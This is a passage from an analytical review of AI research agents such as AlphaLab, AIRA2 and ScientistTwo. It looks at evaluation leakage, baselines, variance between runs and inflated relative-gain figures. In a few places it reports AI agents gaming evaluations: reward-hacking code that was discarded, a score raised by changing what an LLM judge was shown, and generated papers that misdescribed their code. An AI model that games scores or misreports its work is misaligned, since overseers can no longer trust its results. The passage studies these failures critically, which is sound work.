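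Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, tried to fix the problem by taking evaluation away from the agents, a method they call *hidden consistent evaluation*. Before the search starts, their system randomly divides the labelled data into 80% for training, 10% for scoring solutions during the search and 10% for the final choice, and this split never changes. A separate program scores each solution, and the agents see the score but not the answers used to compute it. The published result comes from the competition's own test data.

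They tested it on 30 competitions, with three runs of each, and measured success by percentile rank:

percentile rank = 100 × (entrants − agent's position) ÷ (entrants − 1)

An agent that comes 10th out of 1,000 has a percentile rank of 99.1. All three versions in this table used Gemini 3.0 Pro, and the standard errors are about 4 points:

| Version of AIRA2 | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
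| Full system, eight processors | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |
| Agents evaluate themselves, eight processors | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Hidden evaluation, one processor | 41.3 | 56.8 | 63.5 |

Hidden evaluation added 15.0 points after one day and 19.7 after three. (The paper's text gives 13.0 and 18.4, which do not match its table.) Over the first day, removing hidden evaluation lowered the score as much as removing seven of the eight processors. After that, the agents that evaluated themselves stopped improving despite two more days of computing time, while the other versions kept improving.

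Self-evaluation goes wrong partly because solutions can be tested on different validation splits. If solution A has a true accuracy of 80% but scores 84% on an easy split, while solution B has a true accuracy of 82% and scores 82%, the search will build on A even though B is better. Bugs do more lasting harm. Hambardzumyan and colleagues saw faulty evaluation code give perfect scores regardless of the data, and the search could not progress because no later solution could score higher.

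Hambardzumyan and colleagues also compared choosing the final solution with the data that had guided the search and choosing it with the held-out 10%. The difference was marginal, and test performance continued to rise over time with either method. They conclude that the decline earlier researchers had blamed on overfitting came mainly from inconsistent evaluation, though they do not rule out that true overfitting could become a problem as agents get more computing power. A gap of about 4 points remained between the chosen solutions and those with the best test scores.

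This finding is partly reassuring about AlphaLab, which gave all its traffic models the same fixed test. If AIRA2 is a guide, reusing that test probably did not lead the agents to pick a much worse model than they could have. But even if the agents picked the right model, AlphaLab's published traffic scores may be too good, because the scores seem to come from the same forecasts that guided the search. By contrast, Hambardzumyan and colleagues took their published results from test data that had played no part in the search, whichever method they used to choose the winning model.

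### Forecasting data that did not exist yet

Holding back part of an old dataset for testing doesn't stop an agent from benefiting from earlier work on that dataset. Hogan and colleagues trace the traffic data to a 2018 paper, so the base models could have been trained on years of published work about the data. An agent that looks up promising designs on the web also starts from what others have learned, possibly including which designs suit these particular sensors. That is a sensible way to do research, but it means a good score on these data may not predict a good score on a new road network.

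Readings collected after the agent's design was fixed would be a better test. The developers would freeze AlphaLab's code and prompts, let it choose a model using past data, and publish that model along with a tuned baseline. Both would then forecast each new day for, say, 12 weeks, with no changes except retraining on a schedule set in advance. This would give 84 days of results instead of seven, and neither the agents nor their developers could have seen the answers beforehand.

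Hogan and colleagues report no test like this for forecasting. Their closest result comes from a live Kaggle competition, organised by Nvidia, in which entrants fine-tuned one of the company's Nemotron language models to reason better. Rappazzo said that the team joined late, so AlphaLab ran only about ten rounds of experiments, but it still finished in the top 12% of submissions. This result avoids several weaknesses of the traffic result, because the developers did not choose the data or the scoring and they faced rivals who were trying to win. However, the task was not time-series forecasting, and Rappazzo did not say how much people had helped.

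He also said that AlphaLab had improved a handful of Morgan Stanley's internal models, which were going through risk checks before production. Much of his team's work is forecasting, and a forecasting model in daily use has to predict values that nobody knows yet. Comparing those models with the versions they replaced would provide better evidence than the traffic score, but the bank has not published such a comparison.

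## Separating the agent's contribution from simple search and luck

A trustworthy score shows that a campaign produced a good kernel, training recipe or forecast, but not that the campaign needed an elaborate harness. The base model might have written something nearly as good in one call, a much simpler program might have reached the same result with the same number of experiments, and any single campaign can succeed by luck.

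To measure what the harness adds, researchers can give the same task, starting program and evaluator to simpler methods:

| Simpler method | How it works | What beating it shows |
|---|---|---|
| One call | The base model answers once | Running experiments helps in some way |
| Independent samples | The base model answers many times without seeing earlier results, and the best answer wins | Feedback helps, beyond the benefit of more attempts |
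| Greedy loop | The base model edits one program and keeps each improvement | The extra roles, memory and parallel branches help |
| Random search | A program draws settings at random from ranges that a person has set | An informed choice of experiments helps |
| Classical optimiser | A statistical method picks the next settings from earlier scores | The language model's knowledge, or its freedom to edit code, helps |

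These comparisons are fair only when both methods use the same resources, whether measured in model fees, processor time or number of experiments. If an agent tests 50 programs and reports the best one, the method it is compared with should also get 50 tries.

### What AlphaLab's 22% compares

In pretraining, AlphaLab with GPT-5.2 scored 0.970 bits per byte, compared with 1.248 for a single call to GPT-5.2. This is the 22% improvement reported in the paper's abstract. But the AlphaLab campaign cost about $150 in model fees, while the single call, with one retry, cost less than $1. Hogan and colleagues describe the call as a deliberately minimal baseline and a lower bound.

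A simple greedy loop with GPT-5.2 ran for 50 iterations and cost about $50. It kept only three changes and finished at 1.020, which leaves AlphaLab with a 5% advantage. Measured against a single model call, the loop achieved about four-fifths of AlphaLab's improvement.

The comparison doesn't include independent samples. The valid scores in AlphaLab's own GPT-5.2 campaign ranged from 0.970 to 1.471, so one attempt at 1.248 is a poor guide to the best of 50. If single answers averaged 1.248 with a standard deviation of 0.1 (a figure invented for this example), the best of 50 would score about 1.02 on average, the same as the greedy loop, without any feedback between attempts.

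The cost figures are also uncertain. Hogan and colleagues estimate that the main campaign, which used 84 million input tokens, cost $150, but that each repeat of its experiment phase cost only $50 to $70, although the repeats used 74 to 97 million tokens. If the lower estimate is also right for the main campaign, AlphaLab cost little more than the greedy loop, and the 5% figure comes from a nearly equal-cost comparison.

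These baselines all used GPT-5.2. The paper doesn't report a greedy loop with Claude Opus 4.6, whose AlphaLab campaign scored 0.758, so we can't tell from it how much of that score depends on the harness. Switching AlphaLab from GPT-5.2 to Opus improved the score by 0.21, about four times the gap between the greedy loop and the full system.

### Five runs of the same campaign

A 5% gap between two single runs means little unless it is large compared with the variation between identical runs. AlphaLab is unusual in providing a way to check this. Hogan and colleagues ran the experiment phase with GPT-5.2 five times, including the main run, using the same exploration notes and evaluator. Each run's best score was 0.964, 0.970, 1.006, 1.011 or 1.020, giving a mean of 0.994 and a standard deviation of 0.025.

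The greedy loop's 1.020 is therefore 0.026 worse than AlphaLab's average. To judge whether a single new result differs from a sample of five, a statistician would divide that gap by the uncertainty in both the new result and the sample mean:

t = (1.020 − 0.994) ÷ (0.025 × √(1 + 1/5)) ≈ 0.9

With five runs, t would have to exceed about 2.8 to pass the usual 5% threshold. A value of 0.9 is ordinary for a sixth run of the same system. The calculation assumes that greedy loops vary as much as AlphaLab campaigns, but nobody has measured whether they do.

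Hogan and colleagues interpret the same numbers more favourably, arguing that AlphaLab's advantage seems robust to chance because all five of its runs matched or beat the greedy loop. But even if the two methods were equally good, the greedy loop's single run would come last among the six one time in six.

The result doesn't show that the two are equally good either. If the true difference is 0.026, researchers would need about 16 runs of each system for an 80% chance of detecting it. At the lower cost estimate, those runs would require roughly $1,800 in model fees and over 500 processor-hours. Hogan and colleagues spent about $2,500 on model fees for all their experiments, so they could have afforded this test if they had concentrated on this one comparison.

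The repeated runs also change how to interpret the *ablations*, experiments that remove one part of a system to see how much worse it does. Without the playbook, AlphaLab scored 0.994, which is exactly the full system's average, so the ablation is no evidence that the playbook helps. Hogan and colleagues report a 2.5% loss because they compare 0.994 with the main run's 0.970, which was the second best of five runs. A single run could easily miss a modest benefit from the playbook, or modest harm from a rule such as "use byte tokenization".

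Skipping the exploration phase had a much bigger effect. That run scored 1.091, a difference that gives a t of about 3.5 and would happen by chance less than 3% of the time. This is the best evidence in the paper that any part of the harness helps. However, all five full runs used the same exploration notes, so the result only shows that those notes were useful, and another exploration might have produced worse ones. Hogan and colleagues also say that without exploration, the agent did not discover that it helps to train on the questions as well as the answers. If including the questions also changed the validation text, part of the gap comes from an easier test.

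The greedy loop, at 1.020, did better than AlphaLab without its exploration phase. The paper doesn't state whether the loop had the exploration notes. If it didn't have them, it beat AlphaLab's team of agents when neither had the notes, and the notes might have improved the loop as well. Running the greedy loop and AlphaLab's experiment phase, each with and without the notes, would settle this.

### Lucky campaigns and lucky measurements

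The selection effect applies to whole campaigns as well as to single experiments. For scores that follow a normal distribution, the expected advantage over the mean depends on the number of runs:

| Number of runs | 2 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected advantage of the best run, in standard deviations | 0.56 | 1.03 | 1.16 | 1.77 | 2.25 |

AlphaLab's five runs had a mean score of 0.994 and a standard deviation of 0.025, so the expected best score is 0.994 − 1.16 × 0.025, or about 0.965. The actual best was 0.964. This close match shows that ordinary variation between runs is enough to explain the best score, although it is not an independent test because the mean and standard deviation come from the same five runs.

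Hogan and colleagues suggest launching several campaigns and keeping the best result. That is sensible for someone who wants a good model and can afford the runs, but a comparison between systems must give each one the same number of runs. Five greedy loops that averaged 1.020 and varied as much as AlphaLab's campaigns would have an expected best of 0.991, slightly better than AlphaLab's average.

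Luck can affect a campaign's result in two ways. The agent may happen to try a good idea early and find a recipe that really is better, so its advantage persists on retraining. Or an ordinary recipe may score well by chance, and the advantage disappears on retraining. AlphaLab's results probably reflect both. According to the paper's failure analysis, two of the repeats never settled on a productive kind of network, which is luck of the first kind. The second kind is also likely because other jobs slowed some of the training runs, so a recipe may have won partly because nothing else was running on its processor. Retraining each campaign's winner several times on idle processors would separate the two.

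Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the second kind of luck. If candidates truly differ with a standard deviation of s and each measurement adds noise with a standard deviation of e, then the share of the winner's apparent lead over the average candidate that is real is:

real share = s² ÷ (s² + e²)

Suppose an agent tries four edits, with s = 0.003 bits per byte and e = 0.004. The scores then vary with a standard deviation of 0.005, and the best of the four looks about 0.0052 better than the average edit. Real differences account for 0.36 of the variance, so the best edit's true lead is about 0.0019. The formula assumes that the measurements are independent of earlier choices, so it doesn't cover a loop that reuses the same test many times.

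Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions for classification and arithmetic tasks. Each loop kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of questions, and the researchers also scored the results on 600 held-out questions. The loop's final score was 13 to 20 percentage points too high when it used 16 questions to choose rewrites, and 1 to 5 points too high when it used 256. After the first rewrite, between 4% and 39% of proposals were real improvements, depending on the model and task.

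Stricter rules for accepting a change did not produce better final instructions than the greedy rule, possibly because a change that scores well by luck raises the score later changes must beat, so the loop rejects many of them, including some good ones. This could also affect a greedy loop that trains models on a noisy machine, and might help explain why the pretraining loop kept only three changes in 50 attempts. But the experiments involved rewriting prompts, where the noise comes from the small number of questions, so the size of the effect can't be assumed to be the same for model training.

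### Comparisons in the other two domains

AlphaLab's baselines cover two of its three domains. All the results below use GPT-5.2, and each baseline ran once:

| Domain | One call | Greedy loop | AlphaLab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining, bits per byte (lower is better) | 1.248 | 1.020 | 0.970 |
| Traffic, RMSE (lower is better) | 0.02686 | 0.02779 | 0.02204 |
| Kernels, mean speedup (higher is better) | not reported | not reported | 4.40 |

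On traffic, 50 iterations of the greedy loop did worse than a single call. Hogan and colleagues attribute this to path dependence, saying that the loop built on its first program and got stuck, while the single call happened to produce a better design. Since a greedy loop never accepts a worse score, its starting program must have scored worse than the single call's program. Starting both from the same program would have prevented this result, except for noise in the scores.

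On traffic, AlphaLab beat the greedy loop by 21%, a much larger lead than in pretraining, and the single call by 18%. If traffic campaigns vary by about 2.5%, as the pretraining campaigns did, luck can't explain gaps this large. The traffic results are therefore better evidence than the pretraining results that the harness adds something.

But the greedy loop was a weak baseline. The linear model DLinear reached 0.0234 in AlphaLab's own experiments, 16% better than the loop's final result. A person who knew the forecasting literature could have tried DLinear in the first hour. AlphaLab's web searches and exploration phase probably supplied this kind of knowledge. If so, the gain is real, but it doesn't show that a Strategist, many Workers and a playbook are needed to achieve it.

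Hogan and colleagues ran their ablations only in pretraining, because experiments there are quickest. It is unknown whether exploration helps as much on traffic, or whether the playbook helps or hurts on kernels. The playbook could matter more on kernels, where one campaign includes many tasks and a trick from one task often applies to the next.

Hogan and colleagues' central finding is that different base models discover different solutions in every domain. They also note that neither GPT-5.2 nor Opus was best in all of them. GPT-5.2 led on kernels, while Opus led on pretraining and, narrowly, on traffic. Only the pretraining lead is clearly larger than chance would explain. On kernels, the order depends on the measure. GPT-5.2 had the higher mean speedup over plain PyTorch (3.47 against 3.27), but a larger share of Opus's correct kernels were faster than plain PyTorch (87% against 75%).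 The two models attempted different sets of tasks, so these figures are hard to compare.

Hogan and colleagues conclude that campaigns with several models search more widely. But for the same cost, one could run two campaigns with the better model instead of one with each. In pretraining, the GPT-5.2 campaign did not improve on Opus's result, whereas a second Opus campaign might have.

### Language models against classical optimisers

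AlphaLab has no classical optimiser among its baselines, but other researchers have made that comparison. In the experiment by Ferreira and colleagues on Karpathy's autoresearch script, the best average score came from a hybrid of a language model and a classical optimiser. The table gives each method's average over three runs:

| Method | Can edit code? | Bits per byte | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
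| Centaur, a hybrid of CMA-ES and Opus 4.6 | No | 0.9739 | 0.0012 |
| Tree-structured Parzen estimator | No | 0.9768 | 0.0019 |
| Agent with Opus 4.6 | Yes | 0.9770 | 0.0027 |
| CMA-ES | No | 0.9785 | 0.0036 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | Yes | 0.9814 | 0.0046 |
| Random search | No | 0.9873 | 0.0021 |
| Agent with Qwen3.5-27B | No | 0.9904 | 0.0002 |

Random search beat the agent that could only change the script's 14 settings, even though 56% of the random trials ran out of memory. The agent's trials rarely crashed, but it made tiny changes and stayed close to its starting point until the budget ran out. With every setting rescaled to run from 0 to 1, its average step between trials was 0.057, compared with 1.38 for random search.

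CMA-ES draws new settings from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts the distribution towards the settings that scored well. Its three runs finished between 0.9741 and 0.9829. A team that ran it only once could have reported a result almost as good as the hybrid's or one worse than the Qwen agent's average.

Centaur, the hybrid, uses CMA-ES for most trials. In about 30% of them, a language model receives the optimiser's proposal and internal state and can override the proposal. CMA-ES learns from the result whether or not the model overrides it. In one successful trial, the model replaced a batch size of 61 with 64, which suits the hardware, and chose an attention pattern that needs less compute. The score worsened to 0.9902 when the Qwen model controlled 80% of the trials, so the language model was more useful for occasional overrides than for running most of the search.

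With Opus, the hybrid leads the best classical method by about 2.2 standard errors, which is suggestive but not firm evidence with three runs each. The 24-hour budget excludes language-model inference time, so the methods that use language models take longer than the table implies.

A comparison can also be unfair because the two methods start from different configurations. Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026), in *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, tested a language model that advises on settings for standard classifiers, using eight tabular datasets with five repetitions of each. After one evaluation, the adviser's cross-validation accuracy was 88.7%, compared with 83.7% for random search. But the adviser's first configuration was a fixed default that the program tried before calling the language model.

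Over the next 11 evaluations, the model's own suggestions added 0.40 percentage points in cross-validation and nothing on held-out data. Random search, starting from the same default, caught up within five evaluations and was 0.37 points ahead after 12. Most datasets were too easy to show a difference between the methods on held-out data. On the one that did show a difference, random search reached 82.4%, while the model stayed at 73.3%, about the same as the default.

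Research agents usually start with much more help than one default configuration. For example, AlphaLab's background document for pretraining recommended ranges for the number of layers and the width before the first experiment. A fair classical search baseline would start from the same program and search within those ranges.

Choosing between different kinds of model should suit a language model better than adjusting numbers. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) reports a result consistent with this from a search for models that detect collisions in dashcam video. Two agents, running on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose the network that processes the video, a second network that tracks changes over time, and the training settings. After 50 experiments, their best model had an average precision of 0.985 (1 would be perfect), compared with 0.965 for random search. The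 choice of architecture explained 94% of the variation in scores, so it helped a great deal to know which video network to try.

The comparison was not equal, however. Li counts the agents' 50 experiments from the last of several bug fixes, when the system had completed about 7,500 others. The agents could see a leaderboard of earlier results, while random search started with nothing. The study's classical optimiser is not a fair comparison either, because it could choose only from configurations that the agents had selected. The result is consistent with a real advantage for language models in choosing architectures, but a fair test would start both searches without earlier results.

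### Elaborate harnesses against plain ones

Comparisons with classical optimisers test the value of the language model. Researchers have to run the same model without the scaffolding around it to test how much the scaffolding adds.

Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026), in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, did this with two very simple methods. The first draws independent programs from the model and keeps the best. The second draws a batch, shows the model a random selection of the programs that ran, and asks for another batch. It doesn't favour high-scoring programs until the final choice. Their opponents were ShinkaEvolve, which evolves programs over many generations, and AIDE, an agent built for Kaggle competitions. The last two columns count the problems on which the simple method did at least as well:

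| Problems | Budget per problem | Opponent | Independent samples | Successive batches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 mathematical bounds | $20 | ShinkaEvolve | 4 | 6 |
| 10 programming-contest problems | 50 programs | ShinkaEvolve | 8 | 8 |
| 10 Kaggle competitions | 24 hours | AIDE | 2 | 6 |

Independent samples did well on the contest problems but poorly on the Kaggle tasks, which are most like AlphaLab's work. Seeing what earlier programs did helps on those tasks, though the batches got that benefit without a complicated search. ShinkaEvolve ran only once on each mathematical problem, so the exact counts could easily change in a rerun.

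Gideoni and colleagues found that the set-up around the search often mattered more than the search itself. When packing circles into a square, ShinkaEvolve reached the best result from its original paper in all three runs with expert hints in its prompt, but in only one of three without them. On another problem, all three methods improved the bound from 0.3521 to 0.3482 after human researchers rewrote the mathematical formulation, a much bigger improvement than any of them had achieved with the old formulation.

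Newer base models may need even simpler harnesses. In *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need*, Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) tested a series of harnesses on Kaggle competitions, with one processor per run and mostly with the open model GLM 5.2. Under a six-hour limit, letting the model run code and inspect files itself, instead of only returning text, made by far the largest difference.

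After that, the choice of search method hardly mattered. In 24-hour runs, the team compared always continuing from the latest solution, always continuing from the best one, balancing good solutions against neglected ones, and starting afresh each time. The largest gap between any two methods was 2.7 percentile points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.4 to 6.6.

Malena, the simplest agent in the study, is one coding session that lasts the full 24 hours, with a short prompt to continue whenever the model stops. On 30 competitions, it won medals in 62.5% of attempts, compared with 47.1% for the best of four published harnesses using the same model. Adding more agents did not help. On a subset of 14 competitions, Malena alone won medals in 55.7% of attempts, while three parallel sessions that could message each other won them in 33.3%. Those sessions shared one processor, so competition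 for hardware may have contributed to the lower rate. AlphaLab's Workers, which have four processors and a playbook, might do better.

Brilliantov and colleagues built Malena and know it better than the systems they compared it with, although they fixed bugs and tried different settings in those too. For the same running time, Malena cost about $12 in model use, compared with $2 for one of the other systems, because a single long session keeps resending its history. Renting the processor for a day adds $24 to $85, so the difference in total cost is proportionally smaller.

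With Gemma 4 31B, the smallest model in the comparison, one of the elaborate harnesses did better than Malena on average, though the difference was within the margin of error. This fits the idea that a harness makes up for what the base model can't do. AlphaLab's roles and review steps may therefore have helped the models of early 2026 more than they would help current ones. Nobody has compared AlphaLab with a single long coding session on AlphaLab's own three domains.

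A simple harness can still perform poorly. In Zou and colleagues' comparison of six agents with the same base model, the greedy loop and the tree search both did much better than the other four. One of those four writes all its ideas at the start and develops each separately, so it can't use the result of one idea to improve the next.

*Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) adds a step to the loop in which the agent proposes several ideas, compares them using a record of similar past attempts, and runs only the most promising. Over 4,000 training runs, loops with this step got better final results on nanochat, image classification and time-series forecasting than the same loops without it. Because the number of training runs was equal, the gain must come from better choices or from chance, and its appearance in three domains makes chance less likely. Comparing ideas requires extra model calls, so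 the method is most attractive where training costs much more than those calls.

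## Results across larger sets of research tasks

AlphaLab's developers chose its three domains and prepared the agent for all of them. In a set of 20 or 100 tasks, one lucky choice has less effect on the overall result, and readers can see how much an agent's results vary from task to task. But people still choose the tasks, and a mediocre agent can look general if the tasks are easy.

### Matching the best published result

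*AIRS-Bench* (Lupidi, Gauri and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 20 tasks from 17 machine-learning papers. Each task consists of a problem, such as judging how similar two sentences are, along with a dataset and a metric. The tasks fall into seven categories, including code, mathematics, proteins, time series and several kinds of work with text. The agent receives a description of the task but no starting code, and has to write code that trains a model. The benchmark compares the model's score on test data with the best published result.

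Agents beat the published result on four of the 20 tasks and fell short on the rest. The count seems to pool all the agents in the study, so a single agent may have won on fewer than four. The agents used base models including GPT-4o, o3-mini and several open models, in two kinds of harness. One improved a single solution step by step, and the other kept many candidates and chose which to develop. Agents in both harnesses could use the internet, so they could draw on published methods.

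Lupidi and colleagues drew their 20 tasks from the leaderboards of Papers with Code, a site that tracked the best published results. They built and tried about 100 tasks, then kept 20 to make the benchmark accurate and affordable. They also favoured problems with room for improvement. Because the tasks are not a random sample of machine-learning research, the success rate of 4 in 20 describes only this set. A set with weaker published results would give a higher rate.

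Later agents have slightly exceeded the score. AIRA2, in which the agents do not handle evaluation, beat the published result on 6 of the 20 tasks. It ran on Gemini 3.0 Pro in its Kaggle experiments, so a stronger base model may explain part of the gain.

### Methods that have to work in several settings

AIRS-Bench rewards a good score on one dataset, which an agent can achieve by careful tuning. *MLS-Bench* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can invent methods that also work elsewhere. Its 140 tasks cover 12 areas and include all three kinds of work that AlphaLab did: pretraining (among the 18 tasks on language models), kernels (among the 10 on efficient systems) and traffic (among the 10 on time series).

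Each task asks for a better version of one component, such as an optimiser or a loss function. The agent receives complete code for at least three strong human methods and may edit only the code that defines that component. It can't train for longer, enlarge the model beyond a limit or search the web. To make sure these restrictions leave enough freedom, Lyu and colleagues implemented every human method within them and rejected any task where a method failed to reproduce its published performance.

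MLS-Bench tests the agent's method in at least three settings, which may differ in dataset, environment or model size. While it works, the agent sees results only from the tests marked as visible. The benchmark therefore tests whether a method transfers, at least between settings that belong to the same research question.

The scoring makes it hard to win in one setting and lose in another. For a measure with no natural upper limit, it first compares the new method's lead over the worst human method with the best human method's lead:

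g = (new method − worst human method) ÷ (best human method − worst human method)

score = 2 ÷ (1 + 3⁻ᵍ) − 1

In each setting, the worst human method scores 0 and the best scores 0.5. A method that beats the worst by twice as much as the best does scores 0.8. The task score is the geometric mean of the scores in each setting, so a method that scores 0 in any setting gets 0 for the whole task. A method that scores 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 in three settings has an ordinary average of 0.57, which is above the best human method's 0.5, but its geometric mean is 0.40.

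This target can be harder to reach than the performance of any single human method, because if different human methods lead in different settings, none of them scores 0.5 in every setting.

Lyu and colleagues tested five base models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on the full set and 15 on a subset of 30 tasks. They found that the agents were far from reliably surpassing the human methods, and that tuning methods was easier than inventing them. Adding search, computing power or background information did not solve the problem by itself. Human experts who assessed the agents' methods found few new mechanisms and often weak justification.

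Newer models have since replaced all five, so the scores may be out of date. The difference between tuning and inventing still matters for interpreting AlphaLab's three headline results, each of which comes from a single fixed test. They are evidence that an agent can tune for a better score in three domains, which is the easier of the two skills in MLS-Bench.

*ResearchGym* (2026) also gives agents long, open-ended research problems, but only ones where success can be measured by running code. It leaves out most tasks that combine text with images or other data, because they need special hardware and large data transfers. *ResearchGym* reports that only the strongest models made real progress, and that even these produced strong results only occasionally. Such an agent can do well in its best run on many tasks without being reliable on any of them.

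### How ScientistTwo works

The largest claim of success comes from Google. In *ScientistTwo*, Nam, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had a research agent try to improve on 107 recent machine-learning papers. They report that it beat the published method on 86 of them (80.4%), with an average relative gain of 25.2%.

ScientistTwo starts from a paper's problem and code, reproduces the published method, lists its weaknesses and proposes ideas that might overcome them. In each round it tests two ideas, one from the original list and one adapted in light of earlier results. It stops after four rounds, or earlier if four ideas succeed. An agent then picks the idea with the best results on the paper's full benchmark. Most of the system's roles run on Gemini 3.6 Flash, but those that write and run experiments use Claude Opus 4.8.

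The next stage is an ablation study of the new method. A critic agent reads the results and can send the method back for changes. ScientistTwo then writes a paper, has a simulated reviewer criticise it, and runs further experiments to answer the criticism. Another agent makes the final decision and can ask for one more revision of the idea itself. On the NeurIPS problems, the process took about two and a half days and cost $3,765 per problem on average. At that price, all 107 would cost about $400,000, which helps explain why studies this large rarely repeat each task.

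The ablation stage can reveal useless components that an agent might keep if it looked only at the overall score. In one published example, the task was to detect images that belong to none of the categories a classifier has learned. ScientistTwo proposed a method with five parts and named it Procrustes-DS after two of them. In the ablation study, one of these two parts, a way of aligning the network's layers, improved the result by only 0.01%. Another part lowered the score on the hardest test set from 96.83% to 88.02%. The system replaced or removed all five parts, and the revised method beat the published one.

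But the results that guided this redesign came from the same six test sets as the final score, so the reported gain is probably somewhat too large, as with AlphaLab's traffic scores. The same applies to gains on any other problem whose benchmark has no separate validation data.

### The 107 problems and the 21 failures

Nam and colleagues took their problems from papers at three conferences. Of these papers, 38 are from NeurIPS 2025 and 5 from ICLR 2026, all from the test set of AutoSOTA, an earlier system that edits published code to improve one chosen score. The other 64 are ICML 2026 spotlight papers that passed AutoSOTA's filters, which include a check that the results are reproducible.

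| Source | Problems | Successes | Median gain | Mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2025 | 38 | 33 | 7.0% | 13.9% |
| ICLR 2026 | 5 | 4 | 2.2% | 3.8% |
| ICML 2026 spotlights | 64 | 49 | not given | about 35% |
| All | 107 | 86 | 7.7% | 25.2% |

The gains cover only the successes, and the ICML mean follows from the other figures in the table.

These problems suit a research agent because each comes with working code, a known baseline and a test that a program can run. Many papers have none of these, and researchers often spend months creating them. AutoSOTA had also reported improvements on all five ICLR papers, and apparently on most of the NeurIPS ones, so some improvement was known to be possible. ScientistTwo succeeded on 86% of the problems from AutoSOTA's set and 77% of the ICML ones, but chance could explain the difference.

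The human reference is also weaker than the phrase "state of the art" suggests. The agent had to beat a paper's method and had access to that paper's code and results, but the paper's authors didn't get another $3,765 to improve their own method. The result shows that an agent can build on recent published work, but it doesn't compare people and agents on equal terms.

It is harder to tell which kinds of problem ScientistTwo can't solve. Of the 21 failures, 15 came from ICML, five from NeurIPS and one from ICLR. Nam and colleagues explain two of them, and in both cases the agent had improved the score.

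The ICLR failure involved a classifier for medical time series. ScientistTwo's version beat the published one on five of six measures, but the critic agent traced the gain to two standard training techniques, averaging the network's weights and softening the labels. The new mechanism had contributed little, so the system rejected the result. AutoSOTA had counted a similar change to the same paper's method as a success, with a 4.45% gain in accuracy. The other failure with a reported explanation was on an ICML problem, where Nam and colleagues discarded the agent's code because it contained reward hacking.

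ScientistTwo's definition of success is therefore stricter than a simple improvement in score, but looser in one way, because the system has no target measure fixed in advance. An agent compares the old and new results across many datasets and measures and judges which are better. This avoids some bad incentives but gives a new result more ways to count as an improvement.

According to Nam and colleagues, who compare AutoSOTA with their own system, one of AutoSOTA's five gains on the ICLR papers came from changing how the evaluation displayed information to a language-model judge. The method under test stayed the same. When AutoSOTA repeated the evaluation, the score was 0.7557, below the original 0.7586.

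### What an average gain of 25.2% can mean

A relative gain divides an improvement by the old score:

relative gain = (new score − old score) ÷ old score

For an error measure, where lower is better, the numerator is the reduction in error. The result depends heavily on which measure goes into the formula. The two standard measures for Procrustes-DS are AUROC, the chance that a detector correctly ranks a familiar image against an unfamiliar one, and FPR95, the detector's false positive rate when it catches 95% of true positives.

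| Measure | Published method | ScientistTwo's method | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC (higher is better) | 99.30% | 99.56% | 0.3% |
| Distance from a perfect AUROC | 0.70% | 0.44% | 37% |
| FPR95 (lower is better) | 3.76% | 2.17% | 42% |

All three rows describe the same detector, but the detector would count as a trivial improvement in an average that included the first row and as a large one in an average that included the third.

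Nam and colleagues calculated the gains by having Gemini 3.6 Flash read each paper's main results table ten times and averaging what it extracted. The 25.2% figure therefore combines whatever measures those tables contain, and it doesn't show that ScientistTwo's methods are a quarter better in any common unit. A gain in an accuracy that was already near its limit counts for much less than a gain in an error rate that was already near zero.

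The mean is well above the median, which also indicates that a minority of large gains pull up the average. The 86 gains add up to about 2,170 percentage points. If ten were 150% each, the other 76 would average only 8.8%. The median of 7.7% is a better guide to a typical success. Counting the 21 failures as zero lowers the mean to 20.3% and brings the median below 7.7%.

Leaving out failures can make a less successful agent look better. Nam and colleagues reran the five ICLR problems with Gemini 3.8 Flash writing the code instead of Claude Opus 4.8. The number of successes fell from four to three, but the average gain among the successes rose from 3.8% to 16.7%.

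Relative gains can also hide worse results on other measures. One of the ICML papers describes a way to make a language model forget selected training data. ScientistTwo's method raised the overall score from 0.705 to 0.916 (30%) and the privacy score by 74%. But on another measure in the same table, where lower is better, it scored 0.071 against the original's 0.004.

In forecasting, ScientistTwo's DynaSpec-RAG corrects an existing model's output using similar stretches of past data. Over seven datasets, it reduced the average squared error by 2.5% and the average absolute error by 0.2%. The datasets include electricity, weather and exchange rates, so this is a broader test than AlphaLab's one week of traffic. The gain is much smaller than AlphaLab's 25%, but DynaSpec-RAG's baseline was a strong recent model, while AlphaLab's was the previous week's readings.

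### What the integrity audit checked

Nam and colleagues audited the generated papers and their code in four ways. The table shows the results for the ICML problems before and after the system corrected its own work:

| Check | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Running the code again gives the reported scores | 50 of 50 | 49 of 49 |
| The code breaks the task's rules or games the score | 1 of 50 | 0 of 49 |
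| The reference does not exist | 19 of 1,840 | 0 of 1,814 |
| The paper describes what the code does | 39 of 50 | 49 of 49 |

The most serious problem was that 11 of the first 50 papers described a method that differed from their code. The system fixed this by rewriting the descriptions. Nam and colleagues state on the project's website that the audit covers every paper, but the published figures are for the 49 from ICML.

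These checks are valuable, since a reader can't trust a gain that the code doesn't reproduce. But language models carried out much of the audit, and like AlphaLab's Critic, they may miss the same errors as the coding model. In the published report on Procrustes-DS, the auditor re-ran the new method but not the baseline. A relative gain depends on both results, so an unfairly weak baseline could pass this check. Any such weakness would be small in this case, because ScientistTwo's reproduction of the published method came within 0.14 percentage points of the original AUROC.

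The audit also doesn't test whether a paper's conclusions follow from its results. The DynaSpec-RAG paper says its method strictly eliminates "negative transfer", where the retrieved data make a forecast worse, but its table shows an error 1.3% higher than the baseline's on the electricity dataset. The method's safety check uses validation data, so it can't guarantee an improvement on test data.

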